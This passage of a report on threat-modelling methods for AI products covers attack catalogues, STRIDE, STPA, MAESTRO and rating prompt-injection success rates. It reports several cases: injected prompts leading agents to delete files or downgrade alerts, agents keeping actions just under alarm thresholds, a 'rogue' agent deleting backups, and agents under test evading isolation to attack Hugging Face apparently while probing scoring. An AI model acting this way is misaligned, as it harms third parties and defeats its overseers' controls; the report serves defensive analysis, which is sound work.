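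They also report threats beyond ATLAS's coverage, including the theft of commercial language models through their interfaces and the leakage of memorised training data. The comparison by Kiribuchi and colleagues shows that ATLAS already had entries for model extraction and for data leakage from language models, so these findings are better understood as new variants or cases. Preference-guided optimisation is a more distinctive example. The attacker shows a model two versions of an input, asks which it prefers and uses the answer to improve the next version. ATLAS has a general entry for jailbreaks, meaning prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, but a defender would not know from such a general entry to watch for long series of comparisons.

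Foundjem and colleagues list convolutional networks, a design used mainly for images, among the most frequently targeted models. That probably reflects what academics have published more than what attackers do, since researchers have long studied image classifiers. Their examples of such networks include GPT-2, which is not a convolutional network, so the categories need checking before anyone relies on the counts.

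### What OWASP's lists and NIST's taxonomy add

OWASP publishes one top-ten list of risks for applications built on language models and another for those built on agents. Each item is an attack, a design weakness or a kind of failure that developers should look for. Kiribuchi and colleagues praise the language-model list as practical but note that it offers limited insight into attackers' capabilities and methods. The lists therefore complement the catalogues.

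**Excessive agency**, from the language-model list, is the risk of giving an agent more authority than its task requires. Suppose the clinic's assistant only needs to answer questions about opening hours, but a developer has connected it with an account that can also delete appointments. An attack catalogue has no behaviour to record here because nobody has attacked anything yet. ATLAS includes a technique for destroying data through an agent's tools, which could happen later. The OWASP item covers the unnecessary permission itself, which the team can remove now.

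Most of the agent list overlaps with ATLAS, including the items on hijacked goals, poisoned memory and compromised suppliers. The list sometimes shows more clearly than ATLAS what went wrong inside the product. For example, OWASP files the Amazon Q case under tool misuse, and Nguyen and colleagues add in their summary that a setting had automatically approved all of the assistant's tool calls.

**Rogue agents**, the last item on the agent list, has no obvious counterpart in the three catalogues. OWASP's example is an agent that deletes backups to reduce costs. The deletion looks the same as an attacker's, but the agent could be acting on a legitimate request from the company to spend less.

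Another item on the list, insecure communication between agents, involves misplaced trust. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study in which direct prompt injection succeeded in 41.2% of cases and requests from another agent in 82.4%. A model that refused a command from a person might carry it out when another agent sent it. The percentages match 7/17 and 14/17, so they are probably shares of 17 tested models rather than shares of attempts. The weakness therefore seems common, but the figures don't measure how likely a single attempt is to succeed.

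NIST's taxonomy draws on more than 400 references. It separates predictive from generative AI and sorts attacks by objective, such as harming a system's availability or its users' privacy. One threat it lists that ATLAS lacked in mid-2025 is **property inference**. For example, someone might query the clinic's model for missed appointments and learn that a large share of the clinic's patients come from one housing estate. ATLAS does include membership inference, but that concerns only individual records. Removing names from the records helps protect individuals but doesn't change the overall proportions.

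Because the NIST taxonomy sorts attacks by objective, a team that counts its identifiers could count one threat several times. Kiribuchi and colleagues found that the taxonomy lists model poisoning under three identifiers, and that its entries for indirect prompt injection and misaligned outputs describe the same attacks with different aims.

### Harm without an outside attacker

Mandiant's report on AI risk includes a case with no attacker. An accounting agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive calls to other services in less than an hour. Help Net Security puts the cloud charges at about $50,000 and adds that the loop disrupted business transactions in progress.

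ATLAS covers part of this under Cost Harvesting, which describes an attacker who runs up a victim's bills. The financial effect would be the same, but tactics are an attacker's aims, and nobody here was trying to gain access, avoid detection or cause damage. An investigator could fill in only the last column of the matrix. A team that begins by asking who might attack its accounts department could work through the whole matrix without considering this failure.

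In the second case, a system under test carried out a real attack. In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating its agents' hacking abilities when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its findings in August 2026 as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

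For Hugging Face, this was an intrusion from outside, and its defenders could describe the agents' actions with ATT&CK techniques. As in the ARTEX cases, the technique identifiers are the same whether or not a person directs the actions.

OpenAI's problem was different because its threat model for the test would have needed to include the agents themselves and the possibility that they would communicate and leave the test environment. Analysts could use ATT&CK to label what the agents did outside it, but ATT&CK has no tactic for learning how a test is scored. An analyst who filed that behaviour under Discovery or Collection would label the action accurately but explain its cause poorly. The cause matters for prevention because the agents' aim apparently arose from the test that OpenAI had set.

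| | Accounting agent | Agents in the Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the harm | A repeated action | Many agents acting together outside their test |
| Who bore the harm | The agent's operator | Another company |
| Where the tactics fit | The financial effect only | Most of what the victim could observe |
| What the tactics leave out | Why the calls continued | Why the agents attacked, and why the isolation failed |

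### Treating the agent as a threat actor

One response is to add the agent to the list of possible attackers, alongside criminals and dishonest employees. The team then asks what the agent could do with its access if it acted against the operator's interests. The team doesn't have to settle whether an agent can have intentions, because it makes this assumption only to find actions that the system should prevent.

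This approach lets a team keep its existing methods. STRIDE still works, for example, with the agent as the party that might tamper with a record or gain higher privileges. The closest traditional threat is an insider, who also starts with legitimate access. Controls for insiders also carry over, such as narrow permissions and logs that the insider can't edit.

It also leads to stricter tests. Some threats in the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues involve agents that learn the alarm thresholds and keep their actions just below them. An alarm at 1,000 transactions an hour might be adequate against an accidental fault, but an agent that has learned the threshold could make 999 every hour, so the team would also have to limit the total. The Hugging Face incident is good evidence that such caution is reasonable, since the agents found a way to communicate that the test's design was supposed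 to rule out.

The comparison with an insider is weak in two respects. Companies rely partly on employees' fear of dismissal or prosecution, and neither works on software in the same way. Employees also differ from one another, whereas a company may run hundreds of copies of one model. A situation that leads one copy to misbehave may lead many others to do the same, so requiring a second agent's approval gives less protection than requiring a second person's.

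The approach is also a poor fit for the accounting agent. A team that imagined a hostile accountant would think of fraud and stolen records, but might never think of an agent that performs a permitted action thousands of times for no one's benefit.

### Hazard analysis

The alternative comes from safety engineering, where people have long studied unintended harm. A hazard is a system state that can lead to a loss, and engineers use hazard analysis to work out how the system could get into that state.

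In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which dates from the 1940s, a team goes through a system part by part and lists the ways each part can fail and the effects of each failure. In a common version, the team rates each failure's severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiplies the three ratings. For an agent that repeats a paid request, the ratings might be 7, 3 and 8, which gives 168.

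Multiplying the ratings can rank a moderate failure above a catastrophic one. A catastrophic failure rated 10, 2 and 2 scores 40, while a moderate one rated 4, 4 and 4 scores 64. FMEA works best when harm starts with a broken part, but in an AI system, every program may run as its developers intended and the harm may come from how those programs interact.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, deals with interactions more directly. It treats safety as a matter of control: who or what can issue commands, and what information do they have when they do so? An analysis has four steps. Here is a simplified version for an accounting agent, with invented details:

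1. **Define the losses and hazards.** The company could lose money or fail to complete a customer's transaction. The hazard is an agent that spends without limit.
2. **Draw the control structure.** Staff can start and stop the agent. The agent sends requests to paid services, which return results. A billing system reports the costs to staff at the end of the day.
3. **Find the unsafe control actions.** The team examines each command for four kinds of error.
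4. **Find out how each error could happen.** The agent might repeat a request because a result arrived in a format that it did not recognise. Staff might fail to stop it because the billing report comes hours too late.

For the command "send a paid request", the third step could produce this table.

| Kind of error | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent doesn't send a request when one is needed | A customer's payment stays unprocessed |
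| The agent sends a request that causes harm | It pays for a result it already has |
| The agent sends a request too early, too late or in the wrong order | It looks up a balance before the latest payment appears |
| The agent stops too soon or continues too long | It keeps sending requests after the budget has run out |

The last row describes Mandiant's case fairly well, and the team reached it without imagining an attacker. The row also leads to a specific requirement that ordinary code outside the agent must refuse further paid requests once the agent reaches an hourly limit. With a limit of 100 calls and the same average price, the loss would have been about $330. A tester can check this limit by sending 101 requests and confirming that the system refuses the last one, and the result doesn't depend on what the model writes.

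STPA is also useful for the Hugging Face incident. The loss is damage to another company, and the hazard is that agents under test can reach systems outside the test. One unsafe control action is letting the test continue after an agent has left its environment. Staff can avoid this only if they find out in time. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source on 20 July. Any plan that relied on staff to stop the test would have failed because the information came too late.

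Unlike the attack catalogues, the hazard analysis method STPA doesn't list the ways that people or agents get past barriers. A team using it can correctly decide that agents under test must not reach the internet and still choose a barrier with a known flaw. A simple counter would have been enough to stop the accounting agent from looping by accident. But OpenAI needed barriers that would hold while hundreds of capable agents looked for ways around them, so it had reason to choose the barriers with hazard analysis and test them with attack techniques.

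The clinic can combine the methods on a much smaller scale. Suppose its assistant sends appointment reminders through the text-message company and keeps resending the same reminder when a confirmation is delayed. Hazard analysis would lead the clinic to have the booking server limit the number of messages each patient can receive per day. The same limit would reduce the damage if a stranger's email told the assistant to flood a patient with messages. The clinic should test the limit with varied messages as well as identical ones, for example by changing the wording or entering the same telephone number in a different format.

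## How do practitioners combine the catalogues into one method?

Practitioners usually start with a structural method, such as a data flow diagram and STRIDE, to find where an attack could happen. They then look up specific attacks in ATT&CK and ATLAS, and defences in D3FEND or a list of security controls. Several published methods combine these steps, but the evidence for them is mostly worked examples. The method that links ATT&CK to D3FEND most closely includes no AI systems in its examples.

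Each part is incomplete on its own. With STRIDE, the dental clinic's team might notice that someone could tamper with the assistant's notes, but the team would still need ATLAS to learn how attackers do this. If the team began with ATLAS, it would find the technique for poisoning an agent's memory, but it would need its own diagram to check whether the assistant has a memory.

### ISADM: from a diagram to a scored list

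Hasan, Shajeeb and colleagues (2025), in *ISADM*, join STRIDE, ATT&CK and D3FEND in a method for financial companies. A team needs a data flow diagram, ATT&CK's records of attackers in its sector and its own view of how much risk it can accept. The numbering of the steps varies within the paper, but the work goes roughly as follows:

1. Define the scope and describe the system.
2. Draw the data flows and apply STRIDE to each element.
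3. Find the attacker groups in ATT&CK that target the sector, and combine their techniques.
4. Score each technique by the number of groups that use it.
5. Match the STRIDE threat types to ATT&CK tactics.
6. Take one subsystem at a time and note which threat types apply to its elements.
7. Set a threshold score.
8. List the techniques that reach the threshold for each subsystem.
9. Look up countermeasures in D3FEND.
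10. Write the recommendations.

Hasan and colleagues searched ATT&CK for words such as "bank" and "financial" and selected 16 groups. Malicious File, in which someone opens a file that runs the attacker's code, scored 16 because every group used it. A team can also multiply this frequency by an impact rating from 1 to 5.

The main worked example is the theft of about $81 million from Bangladesh Bank in 2016. The attackers got in with phishing emails, stole credentials for the SWIFT payment network and sent fraudulent transfer requests. One result for the bank's mail server, traced through the steps, looks like this:

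| Field | Result |
|---|---|
| Element | Process P14 in the mail server |
| STRIDE threat type | Spoofing |
| ATT&CK tactic | Initial Access |
| ATT&CK technique | Spearphishing Attachment (T1566.001) |
| Frequency | 15 |
| Impact | 5 |
| Frequency × impact | 75, the second-highest score |
| D3FEND countermeasures | Emulated or dynamic file analysis, content quarantine and email filtering |
| Example controls | Open attachments in a sandbox; quarantine suspicious mail |

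The row records why the bank needs each control. If someone later proposes to remove the sandbox, a reviewer can trace it back to the mail server and the attack it was meant to stop.

Matching threat types to whole tactics is coarse, however. In another example, STRIDE identified spoofing as a threat to a backup store. The method matches spoofing to Initial Access, so Spearphishing Attachment went on the store's list, although a backup store doesn't open email. No technique under the Impact tactic reached the threshold of 5, so the list omits destruction of the backups. The matching also leaves out Command and Control, the tactic for communicating with compromised machines. As a result, Ingress Tool Transfer, a technique under that tactic in which an attacker copies more tools onto a victim's machine, appears on none of the subsystem lists despite having the third-highest score.

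The scores are not entirely consistent. File Deletion scores 8 in the full list and 5 in the bank example. Multiplied by its impact rating of 4, these give totals of 32 and 20, and the higher total would move it from fourth place to third.

The other case study is the 2017 breach of Equifax, a credit-reporting company, in which attackers broke in through a web application that the company had not patched. Hasan and colleagues rate this technique as highly frequent, but elsewhere they use it as an example of a rare one. Their worked list of entry techniques that scored 5 or more also omits it. A team that applied the same threshold before the breach could have dropped the technique the attackers used.

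Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the method only on past attacks. Both victims were financial institutions and neither case involved an AI system, so the results don't show how well the method works on AI. A team that tried it on AI would have trouble with two of the steps, because the scoring depends on records of many attacker groups, while ATLAS mainly offers case studies, and D3FEND has no countermeasures linked to prompt injection. The team could still use the traceable rows without difficulty.

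### Extending STRIDE to models and agents

ISADM relies on STRIDE to find threats, but an agent is hard to place on a STRIDE diagram. *Taking Maestro in Stride*, a guide from the security firm Bishop Fox, points out that an agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once. It can also be a trusted insider for one process and a potentially malicious outsider for another. STRIDE software often suggests threats based on the type of element, so a team that draws the agent only as a process may miss some.

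One remedy is to draw each role separately. The clinic's team could do this for its email assistant:

| Role | What the assistant does | A question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Drafts replies | Could an email get it to use privileges that the sender lacks? |
| Data store | Keeps notes for later conversations | Could someone plant or alter a note? |
| Data flow | Carries text from documents into replies | Could one patient's details reach another? |
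| Actor | Sends requests to the booking server | Could another program pose as the assistant? |

Practitioners can also extend STRIDE by using the parallels that Marshall and colleagues drew between attacks on AI and traditional attacks. Their 2019 guidance rates the severity of most of the AI attacks.

| Attack on AI | Traditional parallel | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning data to cause chosen errors | A compromised computer that keeps the attacker on the network | Critical |
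| Poisoning data to ruin its overall quality | Denial of service by an authenticated user | Important |
| Altering inputs to cause random errors | Temporary denial of service | Important |
| Membership inference | A breach of data privacy | Left to privacy staff |

The parallels give security engineers and data scientists a common vocabulary, but they are a poor guide to choosing a remedy. An engineer might respond to denial of service by adding servers, but more servers won't correct a classifier's wrong answers. Marshall and colleagues recommend countering errors caused by altered inputs with measures such as training the model on examples of the attack.

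### MAESTRO: one layer at a time

Practitioners using MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk and Outcome) divide an agent system into layers and look for threats within each layer and between them. Huang (2025) introduced the method in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, published on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit. He argues that STRIDE and five other established methods leave out both attacks on machine learning, such as data poisoning, and the ways agents affect one another.

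The criticism of STRIDE is only partly fair. Poisoning is a form of tampering, and a team can find it once the training data is on the diagram. Huang's case is stronger for agents that collude or compete, because each message between them may be legitimate and the harm may come from the pattern of messages.

The original version has seven layers. It describes its threats in general terms, so a team that wants to know how an attack works can attach an ATLAS or ATT&CK entry to each one. The matches in the last column are illustrations and not part of the framework.

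| Layer | What it covers | Example threat | Possible catalogue entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Agents in contact with users and business applications | An attacker gets an agent to misuse its tools | ATLAS: Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation |
| 6. Security and compliance | Controls for every other layer, including security agents | An attacker evades an AI detector | ATLAS: evasion of a classifier |
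| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tests, logs and monitoring | An attacker interferes with the monitoring tools | ATT&CK: Disable or Modify Tools |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Servers, containers and cloud services | An attacker plants a modified system image | ATT&CK: T1525 |
| 3. Agent frameworks | Software for building agents | An attacker compromises a library | ATT&CK: Supply Chain Compromise (T1195) |
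| 2. Data operations | Training data, databases and document search | An attacker poisons the training data | ATLAS: Poison Training Data |
| 1. Foundation models | The underlying models | An attacker publishes a model with a backdoor | ATLAS: Publish Poisoned Models |

The three middle layers consist largely of ordinary software, so a team that attached only ATLAS techniques would leave them thinly covered.

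The layers have since changed. The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released for open peer review in June, has ten layers in three domains. Some layers apply across the whole system and cover governance, safety, monitoring and identity. A threat model that mentions "layer 6" should therefore give the MAESTRO version.

The published applications show that people can organise threats by MAESTRO's seven layers. Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI*, built a prototype agent for monitoring computer networks and used the layers to find and score its weaknesses. Huang and Habler (2025), in *Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework*, applied them to a protocol that agents use to communicate. This second application is not independent, because Huang created MAESTRO. A better test would be to give one system to two teams, one using MAESTRO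 and the other STRIDE, and compare the threats they found.

Low adoption of threat modelling may be a bigger problem than the choice of layers. Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, describe MAESTRO as a conceptual map and say that developers are putting agents into production without threat models.

### The asset-centric method and models that nobody can inspect

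A company that rents a model can identify MAESTRO's first layer but can't inspect it. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) addresses this problem with a method developed at Intel. The method starts from assets, the things that need protection, such as datasets, models, prompts and outputs.

For each asset, the team records what an attacker could do to it. The attacker might be able to read or change it, permanently or only while the system is using it. For AI, another important possibility is adding to a dataset without being able to read or change the rest. For example, anyone who books an appointment at the clinic can add to the data it uses to predict missed appointments.

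The analysis has four steps, followed by the choice of mitigations:

1. For assets inside the product, work out what an attacker could do by exploiting each known vulnerability.
2. For assets from outside, state what an attacker may already have done to them, and give reasons.
3. Break each known attack down into the capabilities it requires.
4. Compare the requirements with the capabilities from the first two steps.

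An attack is in scope if the attacker could have everything it requires. In logical notation, with R(a) for the requirements of attack a and F for the set of capabilities:

a is in scope ⇔ ∀r ∈ R(a) ∃c ∈ F such that c satisfies r

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues give the example of a backdoor in an image filter that blocks extremist advertisements. The attacker has to poison the training data with images that carry a trigger pattern and are labelled as harmless, and later put the same pattern on an advertisement. An attacker who can poison the data but can't buy advertising space can't use the backdoor.

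Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues let a team narrow its assumptions about how much control an attacker has had over a model from outside, provided that it records why. Acceptable reasons include records of the model's origin, the producer's reputation, and facts about the model itself, such as wide use and study by independent researchers. Assuming complete control would bring almost every attack into scope and would not help the team choose between them.

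The clinic rents the model behind its assistant from a large provider. Its record for a backdoor attack might read:

| Could an attacker do this? | Assumption | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Change the model directly | No | The provider has a good record of protecting its servers |
| Add text to the training data | Yes | The data probably includes public web pages |
| Send the model a trigger | Yes | Anyone can email the assistant |

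A backdoor needs only the last two capabilities, so the attack is in scope even though nobody has found a backdoor in the model. The clinic can't retrain the model, but it can add a defence outside it. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues suggest checking a self-driving car's model against a separate distance sensor. Similarly, the clinic could have the receptionist approve each diary change the assistant proposes before it takes effect.

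The method also reduces repeated work. When MITRE adds a technique to ATLAS, the team can break the technique down into requirements and compare them with the capabilities it has already recorded. Two products that use the same model can share assumptions about it. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues recommend combining this approach with ATLAS, which is sensible because someone still has to discover the attacks.

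The assumptions are described as quantified, but a team ends up with a list of capabilities and reasons, not probabilities. A producer's reputation is also weak evidence, since a careful company can still train on poisoned web pages. The published comparison checks each requirement separately, so a team should run it once for each kind of attacker. Otherwise, the team may combine a receptionist's access with a stranger's and report an attack that neither could carry out.

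The yes-or-no test is a more serious limitation for a language model. In a case study of a company's document-search system, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues list the ability to bypass the prompt filter as one requirement for a jailbreak. The attack would be in scope whether an attacker could bypass the filter on one attempt in a thousand or one in two.

### What changed in Microsoft's guidance

Microsoft's 2026 guidance, *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, also begins with assets but defines them more broadly, to include users' safety, their trust in the system and the integrity of an agent's actions. Microsoft thinks teams tend to neglect abstract assets such as trust, although failures there do the most lasting damage. The guidance also tells teams to decide early which actions the system must never take.

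The guidance covers accidents as well as attacks. Users may overestimate a system's abilities, use its answers for unintended purposes or accept mistakes they can't easily spot. For example, a patient might get a correct answer about opening hours from a clinic's assistant and then trust the assistant on the dose of a painkiller.

| | 2019 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Typical system | A classifier or other trained model | A generative model or agent |
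| Early questions | Who can alter the training data, and how would we know? | What are we protecting, and what must the system never do? |
| Main sources of doubt | Training data and its suppliers | Outside text that reaches prompts, memory or tools |
| Harm without an attacker | A small part of the review | A standard part of the analysis |
| Typical defences | Cleaner data, more robust training and limits on queries | Minimal access, lists of approved destinations and human approval |
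| Setting priorities | A severity for each attack | Impact sets the priority, and likelihood shapes the response |

Marshall and colleagues called data poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning, but the newer guidance lists it as one risk among many. The change fits the products companies now build, because a team that rents a model has little control over its training data but decides which emails, documents and tools the model can access.

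The older questions are still useful for models that a company trains itself. The clinic should ask who can influence its booking data, how it would notice a sudden change and whether it can return to an earlier model. Concern about accidents is not entirely new. The 2019 guidance included questions about how a team would notice wrong outputs that caused no error message, and which of the system's actions could harm customers.

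The 2026 guidance doesn't refer to ATT&CK, ATLAS or D3FEND. A team that follows it will have a good description of what could go wrong and where, but will have to look up the specific attacks itself.

### Dividing an attack between ATLAS and ATT&CK

Most attacks on AI products include some ordinary steps. A common practice is to use ATLAS for the steps that involve the model and ATT&CK for the steps around it. The boundary can be unclear, so it helps to ask whether a step would still work if an ordinary program replaced the model. If it would, the step belongs in ATT&CK. The malicious update to Amazon Q, the coding assistant, divides as follows:

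| Step | Would it work without a model? | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker puts a prompt into a software update | Yes | ATT&CK: Supply Chain Compromise (T1195) |
| The assistant reads the prompt and follows it | No | ATLAS: LLM Prompt Injection |
| The assistant uses its tools to delete files | No, because the model's output triggers the deletion | ATLAS: Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation |

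Practitioners assign each step of an attack to a catalogue based on how the step works, not on what the attacker wants. For example, stealing the password to a company's model account is ordinary credential theft, so it belongs in ATT&CK.

The team should also record how each step of an attack enables the next. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues describe how an ordinary code injection flaw could let someone alter a model's inputs, making a prompt injection possible. If separate groups kept the ATT&CK and ATLAS lists, each might rate its half of the attack as minor. Fixing the code flaw would stop that attack before it reached the model.

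ATT&CK has had its own entries for prompt injection since version 20, so the two catalogues overlap even on steps that involve the model. The clinic could use the ATLAS entry as the main one and note ATT&CK's T1698 beside it, so that staff whose monitoring software uses ATT&CK identifiers can still find the threat. For techniques that ATLAS has taken from ATT&CK, such as Valid Accounts, the ATT&CK entry is usually the better choice because it has more examples and advice on detection.

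### Duplicates, uneven detail and long lists

Combined lists quickly fill with repeated entries. Hasan and colleagues produced 26 rows for a backup subsystem with three elements, but the rows contain only 23 different techniques. Valid Accounts, for instance, appears under both repudiation and elevation of privilege. MAESTRO also repeats entries, listing denial of service as a separate threat in at least four of its original layers.

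Some repetition is useful. A flood of requests to the clinic's booking server and one to its test server are the same kind of attack, but each server needs its own limits. A team can merge two rows when the same control, in the same place, would stop both attacks. The merged row should keep the original identifiers so that the team can update it when a catalogue changes.

Entries also differ in how much they cover. In ISADM's list for the backup subsystem, four rows are different ways to run commands or scripts, such as PowerShell and JavaScript. ATLAS has one technique, with a few variants, that covers prompt injection in any wording. MAESTRO's "Integration Risks" threat is even broader and covers any weakness in the interfaces that connect agents to other systems. The number of entries beside a component is therefore a poor measure of how much danger it is in.

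Two analysts may also classify the same attack differently. Hasan and colleagues admit that their matching is subjective and that a technique can belong to several STRIDE types. When nothing fits exactly, they use the closest match and the analyst's judgement. A short written reason beside each difficult match would let a colleague check it.

The length of the lists may be the hardest problem in practice. The bank diagram in the ISADM paper has 78 elements, so asking about all six STRIDE types for each would take 468 questions. Huang lists 38 threats for the top five layers of MAESTRO alone, without ranking them. ISADM ranks its results by how many known groups use each technique, so new attacks tend to rank lower.

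A team can shorten the list of attacks before rating them. It can remove attacks on components the system doesn't have and attacks whose requirements no attacker could meet, recording why it removed each one. Then it can group the remaining attacks by the route they take. At the clinic, for example, a dozen ways of hiding an instruction in an email all go through the same assistant to the same few tools.

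### Choosing a starting point

The methods overlap enough for a team to start with one and borrow from the others. The clinic would probably do best with STRIDE, plus a written record of its assumptions about the rented model. This judgement is based on what each method requires, since nobody appears to have compared them all on one system.

| Team and system | Starting method | Where to find attacks | Where to find defences |
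|---|---|---|---|
| A small team adding a rented model to an ordinary product | STRIDE, with each of the agent's roles drawn separately | ATLAS for the model, ATT&CK for the rest | Access limits in ordinary code, then ATLAS mitigations |
| A security department protecting mostly ordinary systems in a well-studied sector | ISADM | ATT&CK | D3FEND |
| A team running several agents that communicate | MAESTRO, with the version stated | ATLAS and ATT&CK, attached layer by layer | ATLAS mitigations and general security controls |
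| A team using models or datasets that it can't inspect | The asset-centric method | ATLAS, with each attack broken down into requirements | Controls at any point where the team can block a requirement |
| A team training its own classifier | Microsoft's 2019 questions | ATLAS | Data checks, robust training and a way to restore an earlier model |
| A team whose assistant could harm users through a wrong answer | Microsoft's 2026 guidance, with hazard analysis | ATLAS, after the team has considered accidents | Limits on the assistant's tasks and human approval |

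## How should a team rate an attack that succeeds only some of the time?

A team should rate such an attack by how much harm one success would cause and how likely the attacker is to succeed at least once in all the attempts they can make. Developers often publish the success rate of a single attempt, but a 1% rate poses much more risk if the attacker can try a thousand times than if they can try only once. The rate also depends on what the testers count as a success.

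### What counts as a success

Penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find out what a real attacker could achieve. They usually claim success when they take over an account, read restricted data or gain control of a machine. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Raouf, 2026) describes an attack that does none of these. An assistant sorts alerts for a company's security staff, and an attacker edits a web page that the assistant will consult about an alert, adding an instruction for automated systems to treat it as a false alarm. If the assistant follows the instruction, it downgrades a serious incident and nobody investigates.

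Allahbakhsh and colleagues count an attack as penetration when it makes the AI act against an operational objective, which is an outcome the system has to preserve. A dental clinic's objective might be, "The assistant never gives one patient's details to anyone else." The attack must also be feasible for the attacker in the threat model, so an attack that needs the provider's password doesn't count if the attacker can only send email.

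The testers should write down what counts as failure before they start. They then run the system many times without the malicious text and many times with it, because models also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. Suppose the clinic's assistant leaks a detail in 3 of 300 ordinary runs and in 9 of 300 runs with a malicious email. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven, so the team would need more runs before it blamed the email. It would have to fix the ordinary leaks in either case.

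Allahbakhsh and colleagues distinguish five outcomes of a test, which a team can use as ratings.

| Outcome | Example at the clinic |
|---|---|
| Confirmed penetration | A stranger's email repeatedly gets the assistant to send out another patient's appointment |
| Conditional penetration | The same attack works only when the assistant's memory is switched on |
| Behavioural susceptibility | The email changes the tone of the reply, but no detail leaks |
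| Non-security model failure | The assistant gives the wrong opening hours to an honest patient |
| No observed penetration | All the attacks in the test fail |

They set no success rate for the first outcome and accept that a single example may be enough when the impact is high. That is sensible, but the team must still decide how rare a success must be before it stops mattering.

Published tests also use different criteria for success. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran a contest in which an attack counted only if the agent did something harmful and hid it from the user. The clinic would count a leak whether or not the assistant mentioned it, so the same attacks would score at least as high by its criterion.

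### From one attempt to many

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 1% and n = 100, this gives 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

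| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | Over 99.9% |

The team has to estimate the number of attempts an attacker can make, n, as well as the chance that each one succeeds, p. The number of attempts depends mostly on how the attacker reaches the system. Anyone can email the clinic a thousand times, and a limit per sender does little against someone with many addresses. An attack that requires a visit to the reception desk might allow two or three attempts before the staff become suspicious.

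The formula suits an attack whose first success does all the damage, such as the theft of the whole patient list. When each success does separate damage, the expected number of successes, n × p, is more useful. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts with a 1% success rate and steals one record per success would get about ten records.

### What a clean test allows

If a team runs n attacks and none succeeds, the success rate could still be above zero. To find the highest rate that the result leaves plausible, the team can ask which value of p would produce a clean test only 5% of the time:

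(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 runs without a success, the 95% upper bound is about 1%, and the table above shows that an attacker with 100 attempts at that rate has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. One success in the 300 runs would raise the bound to about 1.6%. The team would need 3,000 runs without a success to lower the bound to 0.1%.

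Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, discusses an email assistant that withstood 6,000 attempts to extract its secrets. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and its prompt told it never to reveal credentials in response to anything in an email. With no successes in 6,000 attempts, the 95% upper confidence bound on the attack's success rate is about 3/6,000, or 0.05%. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

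Even this bound assumes that future attacks will resemble the ones in the test. A test in which 6,000 people typed "ignore your instructions" would provide much less evidence than one with 6,000 different attacks by specialists, though the bound would be calculated the same way.

### How an average can mislead

Suppose a team tests many variants of an attack and finds an average success rate of 1%. Half of the variants never work and the other half work 2% of the time. An attacker who picks one variant at random and sends it 100 times succeeds with this probability:

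½ × 0 + ½ × (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) = 43%

The independent formula gives 63% for the same average. It is too high here because an attacker who has picked a useless variant gains nothing by repeating it. But other attackers facing the same system would do better:

| Attacker's behaviour | Chance of success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| Picks one variant at random and repeats it | 43% |
| Picks a variant at random for every attempt | 63% |
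| Knows which variants can work and uses only those | 87% |

A team should therefore keep the results for each variant separate. In this example, the average success rate is 1%, but none of the variants succeeds at that rate, and a defence that stopped only the half of the variants that work would eliminate the risk from the tested attacks.

### Chains and layers of defence

Many attacks have several steps that must all succeed. For the clinic, a malicious email has to pass the incoming filter (A), persuade the model (B) and produce a reply that passes the outgoing filter (C):

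P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

The vertical line means "given that". Suppose half of the malicious emails pass the first filter, the model follows the instructions in 4% of those, and a quarter of the resulting replies get out. The whole attack then succeeds 0.5% of the time.

The condition after the line is easy to overlook. Suppose the model would have resisted every email that the filter stops, perhaps because the emails that pass are more subtly worded and harder for the model to resist. A test on all the malicious emails, without the filter, would then find that the model obeyed only 2%. Using 2% instead of 4%, the team would calculate a risk of 0.25%, half the real figure.

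Wrongly assuming that failures are independent also makes layers of defence look stronger than they are. Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, together they miss only 1%. But if the second detector misses 80% of the attacks that get past the first, together they miss 8%, which is only slightly better than one detector alone.

Two detectors trained on the same examples or built on the same model tend to fail together. An attacker can also revise a message until it gets past both, and a single fault can switch both off. A second layer helps more when it works differently from the first. For example, a phrase that fools both detectors won't get past a rule in ordinary code that limits the assistant to the sender's own appointments.

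### Measured rates of prompt injection

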